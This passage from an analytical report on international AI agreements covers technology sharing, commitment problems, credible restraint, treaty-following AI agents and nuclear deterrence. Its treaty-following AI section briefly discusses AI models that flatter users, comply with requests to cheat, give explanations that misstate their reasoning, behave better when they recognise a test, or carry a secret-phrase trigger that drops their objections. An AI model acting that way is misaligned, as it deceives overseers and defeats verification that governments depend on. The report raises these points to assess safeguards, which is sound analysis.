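The uranium enrichment company Urenco is a clearer case of joint ownership. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, all NATO allies, agreed to develop gas centrifuges together and sell enriched uranium for power stations. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and must approve any transfer of its technology. The arrangement let West Germany help enrich uranium without building a plant of its own, which might have alarmed its neighbours.

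Joint control did not keep the technology secret. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor and had access to centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with copies of the designs and a list of suppliers, and became a leading figure in the country's enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco now supplies centrifuges to plants in France and the United States as "black boxes", which the customer can use without learning how to make them.

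### A jointly run AI project

Belfield proposes an AI project shared by the United States, its allies and leading companies. Its closest model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which partner countries paid different amounts and received different levels of access. The partners would fund one large computing cluster at a time and decide after each training run whether to pay for the next. Over time, the project could get first claim on the newest chips, and most of the largest training runs would move there.

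The United States would depend on its allies for things the project needs, such as Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips, which would give them some bargaining power. But the allies would depend more on the United States, which would host the clusters, control their security and make the main decisions. If they disagreed with those decisions, they could complain or withdraw.

Belfield argues that a project shared with China is neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage and theft. Urenco's experience supports that caution, since a subcontractor's employee took valuable designs from the company even though allies owned it. Stealing an AI project's main product would be quicker. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that contain the model's abilities, could run the model without rebuilding the infrastructure used to train it.

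A joint US-China project would also leave each government free to run a covert project elsewhere. It could still help, because both governments would know what the shared cluster was doing and each would lose access to it by cheating. But the joint project's staff would learn how to train frontier models, and a government could later employ its own nationals among them on a separate project.

Even an allied project could make agreement with a rival somewhat easier. Belfield points out that partners would need to tell one another when a training run was starting, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. They could pass some of that information to China. China might also think a surprise attack less likely if several governments had to agree to it first. But a single project backed by all of America's allies could convince China that it was about to lose, and push it to race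 harder.

### When a leader can buy a rival's restraint

Stafford and Trager model a race in which the leading state can share technology with a laggard that agrees to stop competing. In each period, either state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery. Discoveries bring immediate benefits, and a state gains more from knowledge its rival lacks. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. At some unknown point, a discovery will produce "transformative AI", which benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other in every later period.

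Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader makes no transfer after the last discovery, transformative AI itself. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. While the deal holds, the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is testing new technology.

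Whether the deal works depends on the value of ordinary discoveries along the way. If that value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If it is very high, no deal is possible, because each state gains too much from its own research. For values in between, the deal may work only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their main example, each period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each new discovery by the leader has a 10% chance of being transformative.

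| The laggard's distance behind, in discoveries | Would the laggard stop? | Would the leader share? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, it has too good a chance of winning | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it is confident of winning anyway | Race |

A deal can be easier to reach when losing the race does more harm. If the harm from losing in this example falls from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard will accept a deal however far behind it is, but the leader no longer offers one because it has less to lose from a race. A leader also has more reason to share if the laggard's research could cause harmful accidents, and it may then keep sharing even with a laggard that has almost no chance of catching up.

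Sharing technology can sustain an agreement in cases where cash payments fail. If the leader pays the laggard to stop racing, the gap between them grows with every discovery. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing before then, so the leader, expecting that, never makes the first payment. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to race if the leader breaks its word. Payments do work for some parameter values in the model, including some for which technology sharing fails.

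Stafford and Trager also examine cases in which one side cannot check the other. A deal can survive even if the laggard can do research in secret, as long as transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or costly enough. It can also survive if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. In that case, the leader hands over one piece of technology at fixed intervals, although an unlucky leader may run out of things to share.

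Under this deal, unlike the halt agreement or Plan A, only the laggard stops. China would have to accept that the United States would reach the most powerful AI first, which neither of the other agreements requires. Under a halt, the leader would make no new discoveries, so it could offer only technology it already had. That supply would run out unless the parties released it slowly.

Real discoveries are also harder to count than those in the model. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead hand over all its research up to a certain date. That would be easier to administer, but the leader might secretly hold back its best work.

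### When help strengthens a cheater

The main objection to sharing AI technology is that a member may later use it to cheat, as Iraq tried with reactor fuel. Sharing chips until both sides had equal compute could even destroy the agreement, because in Gan's model a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up too quickly for either government to pay for enough monitoring.

One reply is to share in stages. The leader could release only models and methods that were a year or two old, and release more as the member built a record of compliance. Belfield's allied project would do something similar with hardware, passing older chips to its partners once a newer generation arrived. A cheater would then start with old technology. However, the leader cannot take back what it has released, so it should withhold anything that would greatly help a covert project.

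Members could also use a model without receiving its weights, much as Urenco's customers use centrifuges they cannot build. The model would stay in a data centre that the supplier controls, and members would send it questions over the internet. The supplier could withdraw access as easily as computing time. But members could still record the answers and train their own models on them, as American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing. Members would also have to let a rival see their questions.

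Hosted access also has a similar weakness to cash in Stafford and Trager's model. The laggard receives something useful but learns little about how to build it, so it falls further behind and its threat to resume the race weakens. A laggard therefore has most reason to distrust the form of sharing that is safest for the leader. Combining hosted access to new models with the delayed release of older methods would give each side some protection.

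Benefits outside AI avoid most of this problem. Lower tariffs, medical supplies or help with electricity grids would do little for a covert training run. Like ordinary trade, they deter cheating only if governments keep them out of unrelated disputes. The supplier must also be willing to withdraw them, even if its own exporters and consumers suffer.

### States that never join

Benefits for members do not restrain a state that is willing to do without them. The NPT's offer of help with civilian nuclear technology attracted most of the world, but failed to bring in several of the governments that most wanted a bomb. Four of the nine countries with nuclear weapons are outside the treaty: India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea says it has left.

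A country outside an AI agreement could endanger the agreement without building superintelligence. MIRI warns that members might move forbidden research there, or that researchers might emigrate there with their expertise. Local scientists could also find more efficient algorithms. Members would have to pay to monitor every such country, and the cost would be highest at the start, when there were many outsiders and few members to share it. MIRI proposes that the founding powers pay for most of the early monitoring so that smaller countries could join more cheaply.

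The most important countries to bring into the agreement are those that already have many AI chips. MIRI expects most of them to join because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. Export controls would keep new chips from countries that stay out, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere in the world. These measures would be more effective against a country with few chips than against a major power.

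If a non-member, including a former member, still seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition would apply the same escalating penalties as it would to a member that cheated, up to cyberattacks and the seizure of hardware. To keep states from escaping the rules by withdrawing, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, MIRI's draft also requires a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. A government that left in order to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse, so enforcing the rule would depend on the coalition's willingness to use force.

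Coercing a country that made no promise is also harder to justify than punishing one that broke its word. Barrett warns that trade penalties can become less credible as they get harsher, and that countries that had no part in setting the rules may see them as illegitimate. Attacks on data centres would face stronger objections. A coalition that had first offered outsiders a fair share of the benefits would have a better case, but the target might still respond with force.

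## Promises that must survive a shift in power

A coalition can coerce an outsider only while the outsider is weaker. Inspections, hostages, embargoes and expulsion likewise deter a government only if its rivals can still respond once they discover a breach. If AI made one country dominant, its government could break the agreement, take back any hostages it had given and do without its rivals' trade. Rivals who expect that have a reason to act before it happens.

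### Why the weaker side might move first

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may conceal or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so that neither knows what the other would accept. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a bargain would suit both sides today but one of them will have reason to break it later. A commitment problem can arise even between governments that understand each other perfectly and want to avoid war.

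Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. One state has a 60% chance of winning today, but its rival's new technology will reduce that to 20% in a year. Fighting now is worth an average of 48 a year to the declining state (60% of 80). A year later, the rising state could expect 64 a year from a war (80% of 80), so it will accept no less in peace, leaving the declining state at most 36.

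Both states would do better with a permanent equal split than with war today, since the rising state could currently expect only 32 from fighting. But the rising state would have no reason to honour the split after the first year. Even if it gave the declining state the entire 100 in that year, by the sixth year the declining state would have received less in total than it could expect from fighting.

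Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives the general condition. If d is the share that war destroys and Δ is the loss in the declining state's chance of winning, a patient declining state fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. Any sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points would have been enough. Powell finds that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, is behind surprise attacks and disputes over land that is itself a source of military strength.

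The condition also depends heavily on how much acting would destroy. If war destroyed half of everything or more, no shift could make it worthwhile, because Δ cannot exceed 100 points. If acting destroyed only 5%, a shift of about 5 points would be enough. Sabotage or a covert AI project might destroy that little, although neither settles a contest as a war does. A government that would never start a nuclear war over a rival's lead in AI might still race or sabotage the rival's data centres.

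Fearon's main illustration is Germany before 1914. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, mainly because a stronger Russia could press its interests in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but it would clearly have had little reason to keep such a promise once it was stronger. Fearon claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

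Tit-for-tat cannot solve the problem if the loser of one round may not survive to play another. Fearon suggests that the rising state could instead give away or limit some sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A leader in AI that shared technology with a laggard, as in Stafford and Trager's model, would be doing something similar.

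The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence. Karl Mueller is more cautious in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He suggests that China's leaders might prefer to let the United States build advanced AI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then be against China's interests.

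### What would still bind a dominant state

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the power to do so. Patell and Guest focus mainly on what they call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way in every field and to keep that ability indefinitely. The promises they study are unilateral, but an AI agreement that let one member pull far ahead would need similar ones.

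Such a promise faces two difficulties. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A government's good behaviour while rivals can resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave when they cannot, and a penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The second is the type shift problem, in which governments and their aims change. Elections bring in new leaders, and existing leaders' ambitions may change as they approach overwhelming power.

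In their model, a rival that trusts the present government will still attack if the probability of such a change exceeds c/V, where c is the rival's loss from a preventive conflict and V is its loss from being dominated. If c is 20 and V is 100, the threshold is 20%. A risk of just over 7% in each of three presidential terms would reach it.

A government can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an action that a government with worse intentions would not take or that gives the government sending the signal a reason to behave. Patell and Guest sort these signals into four kinds.

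| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Would it bind a dominant state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Only if the penalty outweighs the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Spending heavily on a visible gesture | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding research year after year to make AI follow published rules | No |
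| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund for good behaviour | Assets deposited with a third party | Only if the deposit is large enough and stays out of reach |

Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government. If it has already spent 10 on a gesture, it ends up with 90 if it dominates its rival and −10 if it does not, so the gesture does not change its choice. The gesture does not reveal its intentions either, because an aggressive government expects to dominate later and so gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack. It will therefore spend at least as much to look peaceful. Making the gesture in instalments fails for the same reason.

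A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise does change the choice, but in this example it would have to be at least 100. A penalty that large would also deter new leaders from breaking the promise, unless they valued domination even more. Damage to a country's reputation would probably be a much smaller penalty. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited, and other governments would have lost most of their means of retaliating. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country might prefer being an admired source of prosperity to ruling as a tyrant.

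Escrow, in which a country leaves a deposit with a third party, doesn't rely on voters or reputation. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could attack the day after. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips, which could stay in another country indefinitely while Americans used them remotely. The arrangement resembles the hostages in Plan A, and dominance weakens it in the same ways. The chips might be worth little compared with what the US government could seize, and it might take them back by force. The host would have to destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on someone else, so that the United States would have to hit both targets at once to recover them.

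Automatic penalties would not depend on a host's willingness to act. For example, a device might cut the power to important American military data centres when it detected an American first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. A false alarm could be disastrous if the device had no override, but a dominant government might gain control of an override by force or deception.

### Removing the option

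Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which make a forbidden action impossible instead of less attractive. This is the only device in their paper that would in principle bind a dominant state however much it wanted to break its promise. For example, a country might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to overpower another country, or that has them but refuses to use them for that purpose.

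Both versions are hard to make reliable. General ability tends to bring dangerous abilities with it, so developers would have to find and suppress them. A model that refused to design a weapon might still help invent the materials and machines that made one possible, and forbidding that would mean giving up much beneficial science. A restricted system might also help build an unrestricted successor. It could refuse to work on any successor without the same restriction, but then its makers might be unable to correct a mistake in the rule, and someone could use the same technique to make a malicious rule permanent.

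Weapons could have built-in restrictions on their use. In 1986 Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Such a weapon would have to detect whether an attack had happened, when its owner would have reason to fake one and an enemy would have reason to hide one. A simpler rule would be easier to enforce, such as one that disables a missile when it enters a certain country's airspace, because this depends only on the missile's location. Nuclear weapons already have locks against unauthorised use, but those locks don't constrain the government that holds the codes. The restrictions would also have to cover most of an arsenal, and rivals would need to know that nobody was building replacements without them.

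For the near future, Patell and Guest propose several weaker measures. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, limit secrecy around AI-derived weapons, and require the president to consult Congress before attacking another state. One proposed American law on consultation covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no service members and end sooner. These measures would slow a dominant state only while Congress could still restrain the president. Some could also backfire, because rivals might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

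Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if a rival is certain that the United States will become dominant and wants to use that power. It is easier if the rival has doubts. Suppose a rival sees a 70% chance that AI can bring dominance, the same chance that the United States would get it first, and the same chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined risk is 34%, above the 20% limit in the earlier example. Measures that cut the chance of the United States using its dominance this way to 40% would bring the combined risk just below the limit. If the rival were certain that AI can bring dominance and that the United States would get it first, the same measures would leave the risk at 40%, and an attack would still look worthwhile.

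A promise may also need to hold only until a rival catches up, if the rival expects to do so. An agreement that limits the speed of AI progress would make restraint more credible by keeping the gap smaller and making dominance less certain.

### AI that refuses to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for binding governments through AI itself. It defines treaty-following AI as AI agents that obey their government except where an order would violate a particular treaty. An agent here is a system that can pursue a goal over many steps without detailed instructions.

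Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that ordinary AI agents will make treaties easier to break. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to journalists, partly because they have consciences and might face prosecution. An agent loyal only to its government would have neither reason to do so. In experiments, people who delegated tasks to machines behaved more dishonestly, and machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. Replacing staff with AI would also remove people who might have revealed a covert project.

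Suppose a ministry orders a treaty-following AI agent to prepare a training run ten times larger than the halt agreement allows. Before starting, the agent looks for parts of the treaty that the order might violate. If the text is unclear, it compares possible readings and consults other agreed sources, such as an arbitration panel's rulings. It then estimates the probability that the action would breach the treaty. If that exceeds a level the parties have set, the agent refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative, such as a smaller run. Since a full legal analysis of every action would be slow and expensive, the agent might reserve it for doubtful cases or reuse earlier conclusions.

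This order is easy to judge, but many would not be. If a ministry asked for ten runs just below the limit and later combined the results, the agent would have to decide whether they counted as one run. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider two ways to settle such questions. Agents could apply the general rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could write special rules and create a body to decide disputes. The second approach looks safer for an AI agreement because AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so American and Chinese agents might each read the same clause to their own government's advantage. A panel with equal numbers from each side could prevent that, although it might deadlock.

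An agent's explanation of a decision may not reveal how the agent reached it. In one experiment, lawyers asked AI models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questions showed that they had not used the method. One practical response is to ignore the explanations and test the agents on many cases until both governments accept their decisions.

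Such tests have limits too. If an agent made no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate would probably be below 0.1%, by the same arithmetic as for auditing data centres. Even at that rate, an agent that handled a million orders a year could approve up to 1,000 breaches each year. An agent might also recognise the test and behave better than usual, or its makers might have trained it to drop its objections when it saw a secret phrase.

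The other side would then have to check that the agent in use was the one that had passed, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest publishing the treaty text that guides the agents and the standing instructions they receive, but acknowledge that this would not show whether a government really deploys its agents with them. Using the auditing methods described earlier, inspectors could keep a hash of the approved model and its instructions, and rerun random samples of its work in a facility that both governments trust. A sample that failed to match might expose a substitute. But a military agent's work would be among the most sensitive material a government could let a rival inspect, even through a trusted machine.

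Even a perfect check on known agents would not reveal unknown ones. A government could send a forbidden order to another department whose agents the treaty did not cover, or to a model it had trained in secret. An agreement that relies on treaty-following AI therefore requires much the same search for hidden compute as any other AI agreement.

A leading state might promise to share its AI wealth and build that promise into the AI agents that run its ministries, armed forces and laboratories. If the checks on those agents worked, the promise could outlast a shift in power better than a pledge alone. Breaking it would require retraining or replacing the agents while rivals were watching. A dominant government could still do so, but the work would take time and would warn its rivals while some might still be able to respond.

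### Whether AI could overturn nuclear retaliation

All of this matters less if AI cannot make one nuclear power dominant over another. Those who expect dominance say AI might find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them, disable its command systems through cyberattacks, or make missile defence almost perfect. Leopold Aschenbrenner is among those who have suggested that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that sets out the sabotage proposal MAIM, suggests the same.

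Fearon argues otherwise in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear weapons changed warfare by letting a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. An AI boom that made the United States ten times richer would not change that. To escape retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

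A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so thousands of steps would have to work the first time. The target could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack might disable the command systems, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

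Even a highly effective first strike could leave a substantial risk of retaliation. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, roughly China's total, and a first strike destroys each with a probability of 99%. On average six survive, and if defences stop 90% of the survivors, there is still a 45% chance that at least one gets through. To reduce that chance to 1%, defences would have to stop 99.8% of the survivors. These figures assume that the warheads fail independently, but a successful attack on a shared command system could disable hundreds at once. The cyber threat is therefore the more serious part of the opposing case.

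Perfect missile defence would not be enough either, since a bomb can arrive without a missile. A frightened government could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because the United States built missile defences and withdrew from the ABM Treaty. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, they could move to large inland lakes.

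Fearon is not sure what anyone could do about an AI that brainwashed or blackmailed a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the worst problems. He concedes that AI might make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that the resulting effort to protect those forces could itself be dangerous. He also concedes that a country could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a time, if it could disable its rival's military networks while protecting its own.

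Fearon's argument depends heavily on speed, because his countermeasures take months or years and a government might not know it needed them until its rival was ready. But a first strike would also need new sensors, weapons and trained forces, and AI cannot eliminate the time needed to build and test them. The argument is strongest for a country that has a large, varied arsenal and starts adapting early, and weaker for one with few weapons or poorly protected command systems.

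Mueller and Miles Brundage both warn in the same collection that a government might attack because it thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even if the rival could not. Well-protected weapons would reduce that fear, so measures that preserve the ability to retaliate could support an AI agreement. By Powell's condition, these measures would also make war too destructive to be a sensible response to a rival's progress.

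The threat of nuclear retaliation would support only some promises, however. A weaker nuclear power could credibly threaten retaliation to prevent conquest, because survival matters more to the defender than conquest does to the attacker. It could hardly threaten nuclear war over the leading country's failure to share AI profits or its training of a larger model than the treaty allowed. Countries without nuclear weapons, such as Mongolia, would have to rely on an ally even for their survival.
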